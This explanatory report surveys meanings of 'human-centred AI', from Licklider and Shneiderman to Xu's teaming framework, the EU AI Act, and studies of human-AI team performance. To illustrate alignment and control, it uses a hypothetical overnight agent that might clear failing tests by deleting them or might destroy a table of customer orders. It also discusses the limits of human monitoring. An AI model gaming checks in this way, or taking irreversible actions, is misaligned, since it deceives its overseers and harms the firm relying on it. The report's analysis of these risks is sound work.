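# What human-centred AI means to researchers, university institutes and companies, and which meanings make a claim about safety

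## Where the phrase came from and how to test what it claims

Human-centred AI is artificial intelligence designed around people's needs, abilities and, in some versions, rights. The phrase comes from researchers who study how people use computers. Universities have since founded institutes under the name, technology companies have adopted it, and governments have written the similar phrase "human-centric AI" into policy and law. People who use the phrase agree that AI should serve human beings, but they disagree about what that requires, especially whether a machine that serves people may also act without asking them.

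### Machines that extend human thought

The idea is much older than the name. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) proposed that people and computers work in close partnership. Licklider had recorded how he spent his working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by looking things up, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements into comparable form. A machine could do that work, while people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results. People would also step in when something very unlikely happened, because the computer would have no routine for it.

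Licklider distinguished this partnership from a kind of system already common in 1960, which was meant to be fully automatic but had fallen short. The remaining operators in such systems did whatever the engineers had failed to automate, and were there "more to help than to be helped". Licklider did not think the partnership would last for ever. He conceded that machines might one day outdo the brain at most of its work, and he gave people the job of setting goals "at least in the early years". He suggested that this period might last 15 years, then added that it might be 10 or 500.

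The engineer Douglas Engelbart supplied the word that stuck, "augment", in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). He defined augmenting the intellect as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. His example is an architect who designs a hillside building on a screen, working with a computer that Engelbart calls the "clerk". The architect checks whether the building's windows will dazzle drivers on the road above, and the clerk calculates that one will, between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect then decides what to do about it. Augmentation in this sense helps a person do a task better, unlike automation, which does the task in the person's place.

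The field of human-computer interaction (HCI) took up this work when computers reached ordinary offices and homes. Its researchers borrow from psychology, design and engineering. They watch people use software, find where users get stuck, change the design and test it again. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, places the rise of human-centred design in the personal-computer boom of the 1980s, when manufacturers still built most systems for experts and neglected everyone else.

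That approach now has an official definition in part 210 of ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), an international standard usually called ISO 9241-210. ISO reviewed the standard in 2025 and left it unchanged. BSI's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* defines human-centred design as a way of developing systems that people find useful and can use easily, in which designers start from what users need and draw on research into ergonomics and usability. The standard covers vending machines and mobile phones as well as industrial control systems. Its definition identifies whose needs a designer should study but doesn't limit what a machine may do when the user is absent.

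### How far the phrase has spread

"Human-centred AI" became common only after 2019. Mark Ryan (2024), in *We're only human after all*, searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, on 1 February 2023 for six spellings of the phrase. Of the 1,657 results, 1,639 dated from 2019 or later. Ryan also counted at least 27 universities with a laboratory, institute or centre devoted to the approach, and named IBM, Google and Microsoft among the companies that had adopted it. The publication and university counts are both generous, because the search covered every field of a record and so included papers that mention the phrase only in passing, and the university list includes Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which uses a different name. Ryan criticises the phrase and thinks it requires very little of the companies that adopt it, but the growth in its use is hard to dispute.

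*Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI* (2026) reports a newer, narrower count of 795 separate Google Scholar results for 2014 to 2024. The search used only one spelling of the phrase and required a second expression, such as "design principles" or "ethical guidelines", in the same text, so the lower figure does not indicate a decline in the phrase's use.

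Agreement on what human-centred AI means has not grown with the number of papers. In *What is Human-Centeredness in Human-Centered AI?*, Pyae (2025) collected 81 definitions from journals, company websites and international bodies, and extracted 78 different attributes from them. Pyae cut the list to 26, based on how often each attribute appeared and how a panel of experts rated it, then asked 120 AI professionals and other specialists to score each one for importance on a seven-point scale. "Human values" scored highest, averaging 5.91. "Human control" averaged 5.38, and opinion on it varied more than on any attribute ranked above it. The difference in averages is small, and the sample was not random because the survey was shared through LinkedIn and WhatsApp. Still, the spread suggests that respondents disagreed more about how much control people should keep than about whether AI should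 respect human values, which is much easier to agree with.

### Automation, control and oversight

Engineers have long placed machines on a single scale of "levels of automation". The best-known version, which Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000, has ten steps. At the bottom, the person does everything. Further up, the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves. Higher still, it goes ahead unless the person objects in time. At the top, it decides and acts, ignoring the person. On such a scale, more automation always means less human control. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2022), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues instead that a well-designed system can offer high levels of both.

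Suppose a firm uses an AI agent, the "overnight agent", to maintain the software for its online shop. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using software tools such as a browser or a code editor. At six in the evening, an engineer gives the overnight agent a list of faults to fix and goes home. The agent is allowed to change the shop's code, put the changes live and rent extra servers on the firm's account. Nobody checks on it until eight the next morning.

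The system is autonomous because it chooses and carries out steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. Human control is a separate matter. It is a person's ability to direct, foresee, stop and reverse what a system does, and the firm can have some of it even while the engineer sleeps. For example, a spending cap lets the firm foresee the largest possible bill, and a saved copy of yesterday's code lets it reverse a bad change.

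Human oversight is weaker. It means that a person watches or reviews a system that otherwise acts alone, as the engineer does by reading the agent's log the next morning. The engineer may find that the agent deleted a table of customer orders overnight. If nobody kept a copy, the engineer has reviewed the agent's work but cannot recover the data.

Even monitoring automation is harder than it sounds. Phan, O'Neill and Sokol (2022), in *Who is the 'human' in human-centred AI?*, recall an argument that the human-factors researcher Lisanne Bainbridge made in 1983. Designers automate tasks because human operators are fallible, then ask the same fallible humans to check that the automation works. Licklider wanted people on hand for the improbable event. The overnight agent will face that event with no one present, and the engineer will read about it afterwards, perhaps deep in a long log.

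Alignment, a separate property, means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, even when nobody is checking. Suppose the engineer tells the overnight agent to get rid of the errors in the shop's automatic tests. The agent could do that by repairing the code or by deleting the tests, but the engineer wants the code repaired. Control and oversight help people catch a system pursuing the wrong goal or limit the damage, whereas alignment concerns which goal it pursues. A firm can have either without the other. It might run a badly aligned agent that has no access to money or live code, or a well-aligned one that nobody could stop if it made a mistake. Alignment was hardly a problem with Engelbart's clerk, because the architect directed the work from moment to moment.

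### What governments took from the phrase

Governments tend to say "human-centric", and most of them mean something broader than good design. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, called one of its 2019 AI principles "human-centred values and fairness", and Ryan reports that more than 50 countries have adopted the set. In the same year the European Commission's expert group on AI wrote that such systems should work "in the service of humanity and the common good". Sigfrids, Leikas and colleagues (2023), in *Human-centricity in AI governance*, complain that policy papers use the term too ambiguously to guide public bodies. The EU's AI Act is more definite. Its stated aim is to promote "human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence", and Article 14, one of the duties that the Act phases in over several years, puts part of that aim into practice by requiring human oversight of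 high-risk systems, such as medical devices and software for managing staff. The overseers must be able to understand the system, stay aware of possible bias and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to override or stop it, so the legal meaning of "oversight" includes some of what counts as control in the sense above. Calero Valdez, Heine and colleagues, in *The European commitment to human-centered technology*, written while legislators were still finishing the text, warned that it left key terms underdefined. They also pointed out that a large volume of information can lead people to approve a result without checking it, which is a problem for a law that relies on informed overseers. The duty probably would not apply to the overnight agent, because repairing an online shop is not on the list of high-risk uses.

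### Four questions

With so many meanings in circulation, it helps to have a way of telling when somebody who says "human-centred" is promising safety. A safety claim, as the term is used from here on, is a statement that a named property or practice makes a named harm less likely, and that evidence could refute. Four questions pick such claims out:

1. Which harm is meant?
2. What is supposed to prevent it?
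3. Which systems are ruled out?
4. What would show the claim wrong?

One dealer might sell a car by calling it family-friendly, and another by pointing out that it has airbags, which make a driver less likely to die in a head-on crash.

The airbag dealer has named a harm, which matters because a harm has to be named before anyone can count it. "Family-friendly" might refer to safety in a crash, or to a large boot and seats that wipe clean. If it covers all of these, a car that does badly in crashes can still be called family-friendly because it has a large boot.

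A safety claim also needs to name what protects against the harm, so that people can check it. A dealer who promises only that a car "keeps your family safe in a crash" gives the buyer nothing to inspect. If the dealer says the car has an airbag, the buyer can check that it does, and anyone who knows how airbags work can tell what they don't protect against. An airbag cushions the driver's head and chest in a crash, but it doesn't help if the car rolls into a lake.

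The quickest way to test whether a claim has any content is to ask what it rules out. The claim that a car has an airbag rules out every car without one. It is hard to think of a four-door car that "family-friendly" rules out, so a manufacturer can adopt the label without changing how it builds its cars.

Crash records can show whether drivers with airbags die less often than drivers without them, but no record could disprove the claim that a car is "family-friendly". The records have shown harm from airbags as well as benefits. In the 1990s they showed that front airbags in American cars were killing some small children in the passenger seat. Regulators and manufacturers changed the design and told parents to put children in the back. They could do so because the claim about airbags was precise enough to be proved wrong.

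"Family-friendly" describes what a car's makers had in mind. The description can still be honest, and useful to a parent with a pushchair, and people do plenty of good work under descriptions like it. The problem comes when a buyer takes it as a claim about crash safety.

The same difference applies to what a vendor might say about the overnight agent. "Our agent is human-centred" could be true of nearly any product whose designers had talked to a few customers. "Our agent cannot spend more than £200 in a night unless a person approves it" specifies a harm, an unexpected bill, and a limit meant to prevent it. This second claim is false of any agent with free use of the company card, and a single unapproved charge of £5,000 would refute it.

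The following sections apply the first three questions to each usage of "human-centred AI", with the overnight agent as the test case. The fourth question comes later, when the report tests the usages against four kinds of failure, because only a failure can show whether a claim could have been proved wrong.

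## Shneiderman's supertools: high automation under human control

The most detailed design programme under the name "human-centred AI" comes from Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland. He wants computers to do a great deal automatically while people direct them and remain responsible for what they do. He calls such computers supertools. He prefers this word to "agent" and "teammate" because he thinks those words lead designers to give machines decisions that people should keep. He was already making this argument in the 1990s, when the debate was about software agents that recommended films and sold second-hand CDs.

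### The debate with Pattie Maes

In January and March 1997, Shneiderman debated Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory at two conferences on interface design. Maes's group built "software agents", programs that learned a user's interests and acted on them while the user did something else. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from both debates.

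Shneiderman defended "direct manipulation", an approach he had named in 1982. His paper *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces* lists three features. The screen continuously shows the objects that matter to the user. The user acts on them by pointing or pressing labelled buttons, without having to learn a command language. Each action is quick, small and reversible, and its effect appears at once. For example, a user can drag a file into a picture of a waste bin and then drag it out again.

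According to the publicity for CHI 97 (1997), the second of the two conferences, Shneiderman's side held that agents work autonomously, but most people want "control and a sense of accomplishment". His demonstrations were as much about seeing patterns in data as about control. One program plotted 4,700 young offenders as dots, by age and by how many days each had waited for a treatment plan. Some of the dots formed odd lines, which the team took for a bug. Clicking on them revealed people from one county, all brought in on the same day for possessing narcotics. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every pattern that people can spot in a tenth of a second.

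Maes replied that such displays suit trained users and tidy collections of data. She argued that the Web was untidy and changed constantly, that most of its users had no training, and that people with too much to do have always had to delegate. She said she wouldn't want to fix her car's engine even if she had a perfect interface for doing it. In Kasbah, one of her group's systems, a student could tell an agent to sell a CD, asking $12 at first, accepting no less than $9 and finishing within two months, and the agent would do the haggling.

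Maes and Shneiderman agreed more than the billing suggested. Maes said that agents needed good interfaces too, and that users "must never feel out of control". Shneiderman conceded "half a point", accepting that adaptive algorithms could work "below the table", as they do in a car engine, so long as what the user sees stays predictable. Kasbah arguably met that condition, since the seller set the lowest acceptable price in advance.

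They still disagreed about responsibility. Shneiderman argued that the language of "intelligent, autonomous agents" leads people to blame the computer for failures that programmers or operators cause. Maes agreed that people should answer for their agents, but didn't see why agents posed a special problem compared with other software. When a member of the audience asked how much autonomous behaviour direct manipulation could allow, Shneiderman said that he was "sort of not answering", because he did not want to use the questioner's language. He favoured any automation that made people more productive while preserving their sense of control and their responsibility. He did not publish a framework that answers the question until 2020.

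### Two axes instead of one

In a 2020 paper, Shneiderman replaced the single line of the "levels of automation" with a square. One axis runs from low to high automation and the other from low to high human control, so a designer can aim for high levels of both. He illustrates this with a device that gives pain relief to hospital patients, which he redesigns for each corner of the square.

| | Low automation | High automation |
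|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | The patient squeezes a trigger for each dose, and a lock prevents another for 6 to 10 minutes. Other examples: riding a bicycle, playing the piano. | The patient squeezes a trigger, sensors and machine learning set a suitable dose, and hospital staff monitor hundreds of devices from a control centre. Other example: a phone camera. |
| **Low human control** | A drip delivers a fixed amount of morphine at regular intervals. Other examples: clocks, mousetraps, land mines. | The machine chooses the doses from the time of day, the patient's activity and body sensors. Other examples: airbags, pacemakers. |

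The sensors in the bottom-right design can measure the patient's body but, as Shneiderman points out, they do not assess how much pain the patient feels. More engineering might not fix this. In the top-right design, the patient supplies that information by using the trigger. In this case, giving the patient more control also makes the automation work better, which a single scale from "human" to "machine" cannot represent.

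Shneiderman reserves the combination of high automation and high human control for tasks that are complex, poorly understood and different each time. He does not want it for everything. People ride bicycles and bake bread partly for the pleasure of getting good at it, and a machine that did it for them would take away that pleasure. In an interview carried by The Next Web (2022), he called the trade-off between automation and control a misguided "zero-sum game" and gave phone cameras and navigation apps as counterexamples.

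At the March 1997 debate, Maes suggested that Shneiderman's own autofocus camera was a sort of agent. A colleague was using it to photograph the event, and almost all the pictures came out blurred because he did not know that the camera focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame. Shneiderman blamed the photographer, himself for not explaining the camera, and possibly the manufacturer for a design that gave too little feedback. The phone camera he praised in 2020 automates far more, but it previews the picture, so a user who sees it focus on a bush can touch the face behind the bush to refocus.

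Shneiderman also warns against both excessive automation and excessive human control. His main example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner model that was involved in two crashes. Its MCAS software could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, and it relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air. Shneiderman writes that the designers believed the software could not fail. The manual did not mention it, and Boeing did not train pilots to override it.

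"Excessive automation" seems a slightly odd name for what went wrong with MCAS. The software did one narrow thing, and on Shneiderman's account the trouble came from a fragile design that the company kept from the pilots. Pilots who knew about the software and could switch it off would have had much more control with the same amount of automation. So the case is better support for human control (the vertical axis of the square) than for any general limit on automation (the horizontal axis).

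Excessive human control means leaving people free to make deadly mistakes. Shneiderman's remedy is the interlock, a device that blocks a dangerous action. A jet's reverse thrusters will not engage until a gauge in the landing gear registers that the plane is on the ground, and some cars will not start until the driver passes a breath test. Software can do the same by rejecting values outside a permitted range. A cap on the overnight agent's spending is one such interlock.

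*Book Review* (2022), from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), welcomed Shneiderman's book as echoing points that the society's own community had made for 40 years, starting in aviation psychology. That history gives the framework some credibility, but it also means that much of the experience behind it comes from cockpits, where a trained operator sits at the controls for the whole journey.

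The two axes have no units. Shneiderman lists "objective measures of the levels of control and autonomy" among the research still to do. Until those measures exist, two designers can place the same product in different corners and have no way to prove which placement is right.

### Four changes of metaphor

Shneiderman wants designers to change their vocabulary as well as their diagrams. *Human-Centered AI* (Shneiderman, 2021), which outlines a book published the following year, gives a chapter to each of four pairs of metaphors. Each pair contrasts an idea from AI research with the kind of machine he prefers.

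Shneiderman first contrasts intelligent agents with supertools. An agent infers what a person wants and acts on it, whereas a supertool offers choices, shows what it is doing and leaves the person to decide. For instance, a navigation app works out several routes and the driver picks one.

The pairing of teammates and tele-bots concerns machines that share a task with people. A tele-bot is a machine operated from a distance, like a drone or a surgical robot. A surgical robot lets a surgeon make finer cuts than by hand, but the surgeon is still clearly the one who performs the operation. "Computers are not teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners," Shneiderman wrote in 2020. Other researchers who use the name human-centred AI, such as Wei Xu, defend the idea of teaming.

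Assured autonomy is the attempt to show in advance that a system will behave safely when left alone. Shneiderman pairs it with the control centre, where people follow the work on large displays and step in when something goes wrong. In a 2021 essay, he offered NASA's control rooms for its Mars rovers as a model. A radio signal takes several minutes to reach Mars, so nobody can steer a rover from moment to moment. Controllers send a plan, the rover carries it out, and they study the results before sending the next one. The rover works unattended but slowly, and its controllers decide how far it goes between checks.

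In the last pair, social robots and active appliances, Shneiderman applies the same preference to the home. Engineers might build a robot that carries an older person's plates from the table to the kitchen. Shneiderman would put a small dishwasher in or beside the table, so the person can slide the plates in. He thinks the dishwasher would support the person's agency and the robot would erode it, though someone who cannot lift a plate might disagree.

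Some of the predictions accompanying these metaphors now look wrong. In 1997 Shneiderman did not believe that speech would become a generally usable way to work with computers, and he took the failure of chatty bank machines as a sign that human-like interfaces had no future. By 2026 he was proposing improvements to ChatGPT, a chatbot with a human-like conversational style.

Renaming a product does not change what it has permission to do. Shneiderman cares about the words because he thinks "smart" and "intelligent" mislead designers, who then leave out controls that users need. Researchers could at least test this causal claim by giving two groups of designers briefs that differ only in asking for an "agent" or a "tool", and counting the controls each group builds.

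Shneiderman proposes three layers of governance for these machines. Software teams would follow sound engineering practices, including keeping logs modelled on aircraft flight recorders. Each company would build a safety culture, and independent bodies outside it would provide oversight. For that oversight, he would rather strengthen the agencies that already investigate failures in each industry than create a national board for algorithms.

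### "Just a tool"

The argument over words resumed in March 2026, when Shneiderman gave a keynote at CHIIR, a conference on how people search for information. *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI* (Shneiderman, 2026), a message to the online group he runs, describes his exchange with the information scientist Chirag Shah. Shah had recently co-written an article arguing that the phrase "human-AI collaboration" misrepresents what happens when people search with AI. Shneiderman wrote to him that people have goals, intentions and desires, while any computer "is just a tool (or a supertool)". He added that calling computers agents had raised them to the level of human beings and caused many of the misconceptions Shah described.

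Shah agreed that "just a tool" correctly describes AI systems, but replied that it might understate their effects on people. In his view, AI systems, unlike a hammer, change what their users believe, weaken the wish to learn and blur who deserves credit for knowing something, because companies deploy them as if they had agency. He liked the word "supertool" and wished that he had used it.

Both men could accept the word partly because it commits them to so little. Shneiderman can use it to deny that a machine has intentions, while Shah can use it to acknowledge that the machine is far more consequential than a hammer. Someone could hold both views and still not know whether a given supertool should be able to delete a database. The same message reports an experiment by Myra Cheng and colleagues that bears more directly on harm. People who received flattering answers from an AI became more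 convinced that they were right, and less willing to apologise or repair a relationship. Shneiderman was particularly interested in the finding that flattery made people less ready to accept responsibility. This fits his long-standing worry, although the experiment tested the effects of flattery, not of seeing the AI as an agent or a tool.

Shneiderman's practical proposal is a control panel for chatbots. The user still starts by typing a request in ordinary language, but the screen also shows goals, styles, tones and formats to choose from, with buttons, sliders and menus for refining the result. According to Shneiderman, ChatGPT had 25 built-in styles at the time, and most users did not know they existed. People find it easier to recognise an option than to recall one unprompted, so a panel should help them ask for what they want. AI would still set the defaults and make recommendations,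 much as he had conceded to Maes in 1997.

Shneiderman believes that the panel would lead users to take on more ambitious tasks. Shah suggested testing this through a competition to build a search interface that is "measurably better for learning than a blank prompt window". The panel should be studied, as Shneiderman himself asked of the other side in 1997, when he ended his case by begging them to stop arguing about whose system was friendlier and "do your studies".

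Ryen White, who has written in favour of AI agents for search, wrote to Shneiderman after the conference that questions of control were especially interesting given AI's emerging ability to handle "long-running, complex tasks" and new ways of coordinating agents. Shneiderman quotes the remark but doesn't discuss it. His panel helps a user shape a request and then revise the answer while at the screen, but the firm's engineer is away from the screen between six in the evening and eight the next morning.

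### Where a machine may act alone

Shneiderman's earlier work goes further towards answering White. Shneiderman accepts that some machines belong in the bottom-right corner of the square, with high automation and little human control. Airbags, anti-lock brakes, pacemakers and implanted defibrillators are there because they must act before any person could. Because their failure can do so much harm, Shneiderman requires extremely careful design, extensive testing, and monitoring of the devices in use so that engineers can keep improving them.

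He also allows tasks to move into that corner as people come to understand them. Lifts, for example, once had human operators. Today they coordinate with one another, open their doors only at a floor and have triply redundant systems to stop them falling. Passengers press a button, and firefighters can override the automation. Designers could automate all this because lift shafts are much alike. Shneiderman hopes cars will move into that corner too, but he expects this to require better roads and regional traffic-management centres as well as better cars.

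Shneiderman's position on weapons is less settled. The 2020 paper includes "defensive weapons systems" among the machines that act too fast for human control. A year later, he wrote that no weapons system should be fully autonomous, even where the case for autonomy in defence is strong. He may have meant that commanders should still decide when to switch such a system on, but he does not explain. A navy asking whether its anti-missile gun was acceptable could find support for either answer.

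The oldest conditions are the most useful for ordinary software. They come from Shneiderman's work on direct manipulation, in which he considered how office workers might record a series of actions and have the computer repeat them. He wanted the risk to be low, which required a high probability that the program contains no errors, a way to halt and resume it partway through, and an undo command to repair unforeseen damage. These conditions don't require a person to watch the program, so they can apply to one that runs all night.

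### The safety argument and its weak points

Shneiderman never sets out his case for safety as a formal argument, but the pieces fit together like this:

1. Automated systems sometimes fail in situations that their designers did not foresee.
2. People who can see what a system is doing, predict what it will do next, and stop or reverse it can prevent or repair many of those failures.
3. Good design can give people that control without giving up the automation.
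4. Therefore designers who aim for high control and high automation will build safer systems than designers who aim for autonomy first.

The third premise is harder to defend when machines work fast. Suppose the overnight agent takes one step a second. When the engineer returns 14 hours later, it will have taken 50,400 steps, and checking them all at ten seconds each would take 140 hours. Nobody can control such a system by supervising its steps, and Shneiderman acknowledges that people find it hard to stay vigilant when they rarely have anything to do.

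Shneiderman's answer is that people need not control each step. A thermostat switches the heating on and off all night without anyone's approval, yet the household controls the temperature. The household keeps control because the thermostat can do only one thing, a single number expresses what the household wants, and a mistake means a cold bedroom. But the overnight agent can do thousands of different things, no short instruction covers everything the firm cares about, and some of its mistakes can't be undone.

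Speed matters less when people can undo what a machine has done. High-frequency trading programs have caused "flash crashes" that cost billions of dollars in minutes, too fast for anyone to intervene. Shneiderman notes that market managers can often repair the damage afterwards if they have adequate logs of the trades. A hospital cannot undo an overdose in the same way. The two axes, automation and human control, are therefore independent only up to a point. A machine can run at any speed under human control if people can say in advance what they want, limit what it can do and reverse its mistakes. Where they cannot, each increase in speed reduces their control, as the single line implied. In *Human-Centered AI*, a friendly review of Shneiderman's book, Baecker (2022) writes that the greatest remaining challenge lies in areas where human control may not exist or may not seem possible.

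The second premise depends on people having something to contribute when they step in. In 2021, Shneiderman gave a sweeping reason to think they always will. He argued that machines acting on their own could not surpass or replace people in intelligence, creativity or responsibility, in any "meaningful" sense of those words. He also wrote that machine learning fails in novel situations because it lacks common sense and higher cognition.

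The claim was already doubtful for intelligence and creativity when he made it. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one. It won the second game after playing a move so unusual that professional commentators first took it for a mistake. Whether a new idea in a board game counts as "meaningful" creativity depends on how that word is defined, and the essay doesn't define it.

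Most of the safety argument does not depend on the claim. A company that runs an agent is responsible for the result, even if the agent is cleverer than the people there. The 2020 paper relies on a more modest belief, that people and computers are different, which is enough to justify asking what each does well. A machine that is better than its operators at a task may still do something they did not want, so they have a reason to keep the means of stopping it.

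The argument no longer guarantees that people will know when to intervene. If an agent understands the code better than the engineer does, the engineer may cancel a good repair or approve a bad one. One way round this for mathematicians is to write out a proof for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. They can then rely on the result before anyone has followed every step. Software rarely has such a conclusive check. The online shop has automatic tests, but they cover only what somebody thought to test, and the overnight agent might be able to delete them.

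That possibility falls under alignment, which Shneiderman's main texts hardly discuss. The harms he lists in the 2021 essay include flash crashes, fatal accidents with self-driving cars, biased decisions about loans and parole, and targeted advertising built on data that companies collect in secret, but he does not mention human extinction there. In a later article, he urges readers to heed both hopeful and gloomy views of AI. Maryland Today's *Op/ed*, about that article, gives political tyranny and threats to privacy as the dangers on the gloomy side. An agent can clear a list of errors by deleting the tests that detect them without having any intentions, so alignment can matter even if, as Shneiderman insists, only people have intentions. Displays and logs will help the engineer catch this only if they record what the agent did, not just what it reported.

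### What a supertool rules out

Shneiderman wants to prevent accidents and losses that happen because people could not foresee, stop or correct what an automated system did. He also describes a slower harm, in which people stop taking responsibility for their work and lose the skills they would need if the automation failed. His safeguards are displays that show what the system is doing, actions that people can reverse, interlocks on dangerous actions, and the three layers of governance. Some of his proposals are specific enough to count as safety claims. For example, the claim that a lockout between doses makes an overdose less likely identifies a harm and a safeguard, and hospital records could disprove it. The general claim that high control and high automation together make systems safer is harder to test while nobody can measure either one.

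The programme clearly rules out automation that its operators don't know about, like MCAS, and since 2021 it has ruled out fully autonomous weapons. It also excludes machines presented as friends or colleagues. It allows a lot of unattended work if engineers understand the task well and have tested the machine thoroughly, or if people can limit and undo what the machine does.

As the firm has set it up, the overnight agent fails Shneiderman's standard of human control, because it can change the live shop and spend money for 14 hours while nobody sees what it is doing or can stop it. Most faults in an online shop can wait until morning, so the agent does not need to act without human control for the sake of speed, as an airbag does. Repairing unfamiliar code is also complex and different each time, unlike the standardised task of running a lift, and Shneiderman wants people in control of such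 work.

The firm could turn the agent into something close to a supertool without making the engineer stay up. The agent would work on a copy of the shop and be unable to raise its spending limit or touch the backups. It would stop when it reached the limit or needed to do something irreversible. In the morning the engineer would see each proposed change beside the fault it was meant to fix, test it, and decide whether to put it live. Repairs would take longer to reach customers, since one finished at nine in the evening would not go live until the next day.

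## What other researchers mean by the same name

Shneiderman's definition of human-centred AI is the most widely used of those collected from the research literature in *Defining Human-Centered AI* (Schmager, Pappas and Vassilakopoulou, 2023). But many researchers who use the name reject his rule that designers should never treat a computer as a colleague. Others use the name without defining it, and a few critics object to the word "human".

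### Tool and collaborator

Wei Xu, of HCAI Labs in California, set out a version of human-centred AI in 2019, a year before Shneiderman's two axes. As Schmager and colleagues quote it, it has three parts: developers should design ethically and not replace people, make the technology more like human intelligence, and make the results easy to understand and use. The second part is hard to reconcile with Shneiderman's view. He accepts imitating human behaviour as a goal for science, but thinks designers are wrong to apply it to products, because many users want machines they can predict and control.

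In a later framework, the "human-AI joint cognitive system", Xu treats the person and the AI as two thinking parts of one system, whose performance depends on how well they work together. To describe how each part thinks, Xu borrows the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley's 1995 account of how operators keep track of a situation. They notice what is around them, work out what it means and predict what will happen next. Xu applies the same three steps to the machine.

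Xu calls the interaction between a person and an AI system "bidirectional". Either side may start an action, whereas with older software only the person can, so Xu gives AI a double role, "tool + collaborator". For example, a car that drives itself on motorways can detect a lorry ahead, recognise that it is braking and predict that the gap will close, as the driver can by looking through the windscreen. The car also tracks whether the driver's eyes are on the road, and the dashboard shows the driver what the car has detected.

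Xu also wants such systems to read a user's emotions and intentions. Employers in the EU could adopt only part of this, because the AI Act bans software that infers emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons.

Shneiderman objects that calling AI a teammate misleads designers about who is in charge and who is responsible for the result. Xu calls such concerns valid and says that any AI designed as a teammate must leave leadership and "ultimate authority" with people.

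Requiring that a human keep "ultimate authority" removes much of the disagreement, since a team can have a leader. The remaining disagreement is about how much initiative the machine may take. Suppose the driver has fallen asleep and the motorway is about to end. A good teammate would notice and pull over without asking. Shneiderman could hardly object, since he approves of cars that won't start until the driver passes a breath test. But a car that assesses whether its driver is fit to take over is also assessing whether the person in authority is fit to exercise that authority. The condition doesn't settle whether the car or the driver should have control if the driver wakes up and disagrees.

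Xu's texts differ on how much people must do. In *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, Xu (2025) states that human intervention "is required" for both AI and older machines. In a chapter published in January 2026, Xu keeps this rule for older machines but states that for AI, human oversight and authority "remain crucial, while systems may act proactively". The later wording perhaps allows an AI system to work through the night alone under somebody's authority, which the 2025 wording rules out.

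### Whether the pair beats the better partner

Supporters of teaming also expect it to produce better work. Xu expects people and AI together to achieve gains that neither could achieve alone. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments, gives the usual reason, the partners' different strengths. Machines compute fast and find patterns in large amounts of data, while people contribute context and ethical judgement and can adapt to uncertainty. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* uses the same hope of combined strengths to argue that AI should be a team member rather than just a tool.

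In October 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of MIT published a broad test of this idea, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. They pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the pair did worse than whichever partner was better alone. The difference was small, at −0.23 standard deviations, but its 95 per cent confidence interval, from −0.39 to −0.07, excludes zero. Pairs did better than people working without AI, by 0.64 standard deviations.

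In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 69 per cent. In another, people identifying birds from photographs were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 90 per cent. Across the whole collection, pairs tended to do better than the stronger partner alone when that partner was the person, and worse when it was the AI. Pairs also did better at creating content than at making decisions, although few of the experiments tested creation.

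A weaker partner can make a pair less accurate than the stronger partner alone. Suppose the overnight agent's repairs are right 90 times in 100, and the engineer's own would be right 70 times in 100. The engineer overrules the agent on 20 of the 100 repairs but picks them no better than chance. The agent would have got 18 of those 20 right and the engineer gets 14, so the pair gets 86 right instead of 90. To improve on the agent, the engineer has to pick out the repairs it probably got wrong, which is hard for somebody who understands the code less well than the agent does.

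Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis used AI far weaker than today's, but later results look similar. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult cases. Doctors who could consult the chatbot GPT-4 scored 76 per cent, against 74 per cent for those with only their usual sources. GPT-4 alone scored about 90 per cent. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) had 776 Procter & Gamble employees develop product ideas, and found that one person with AI did about as well as two without it. Their main comparison was with unaided people, so it doesn't show whether the employees improved on what the AI would have produced alone.

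Nielsen (2026), in *UX Roundup*, summarises a survey of 217 designers in 43 countries that Jaime Rivera and Marianna Russi carried out in February and March 2026. Of these designers, 71 per cent said they spent significantly more time evaluating and filtering AI output than creating original work, yet 60 per cent called AI an "assistant" rather than a "collaborator". The time figure is self-reported, but it suggests that much of the job is now deciding when to accept the AI's work, a step at which a weaker partner can do damage.

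If AI keeps improving, Xu's hope of better joint performance will conflict with the demand for human authority, because giving a person the final decision will more often lower the average quality of decisions. It may still be a good rule, since an average can count a misspelt product name the same as a deleted table of orders. A firm might accept four extra small mistakes in every hundred repairs if the engineer catches the one that would have closed the shop. Human authority would then have to be justified by the rare disasters it prevents, which the experiments above did not set out to measure.

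### Staying in charge of superintelligence

Jakob Nielsen, a usability specialist known for his rules of thumb for interface design, has considered the extreme case. Nielsen expects superintelligence, an AI better than the most talented people at everything, by about 2030. He thinks people will still control it. His starting point is the lion tamer, who can command a much stronger animal by being cleverer. People won't be cleverer than a superintelligence, so he looks for another advantage and finds it in the fact that people are animals. The argument runs as follows:

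1. Evolution gave animals the drive to dominate, survive and reproduce.
2. People designed AI, so it has no such drives.
3. An AI without desires of its own will do what it is told.
4. People will therefore keep "agency", meaning that they will decide what AI should do.

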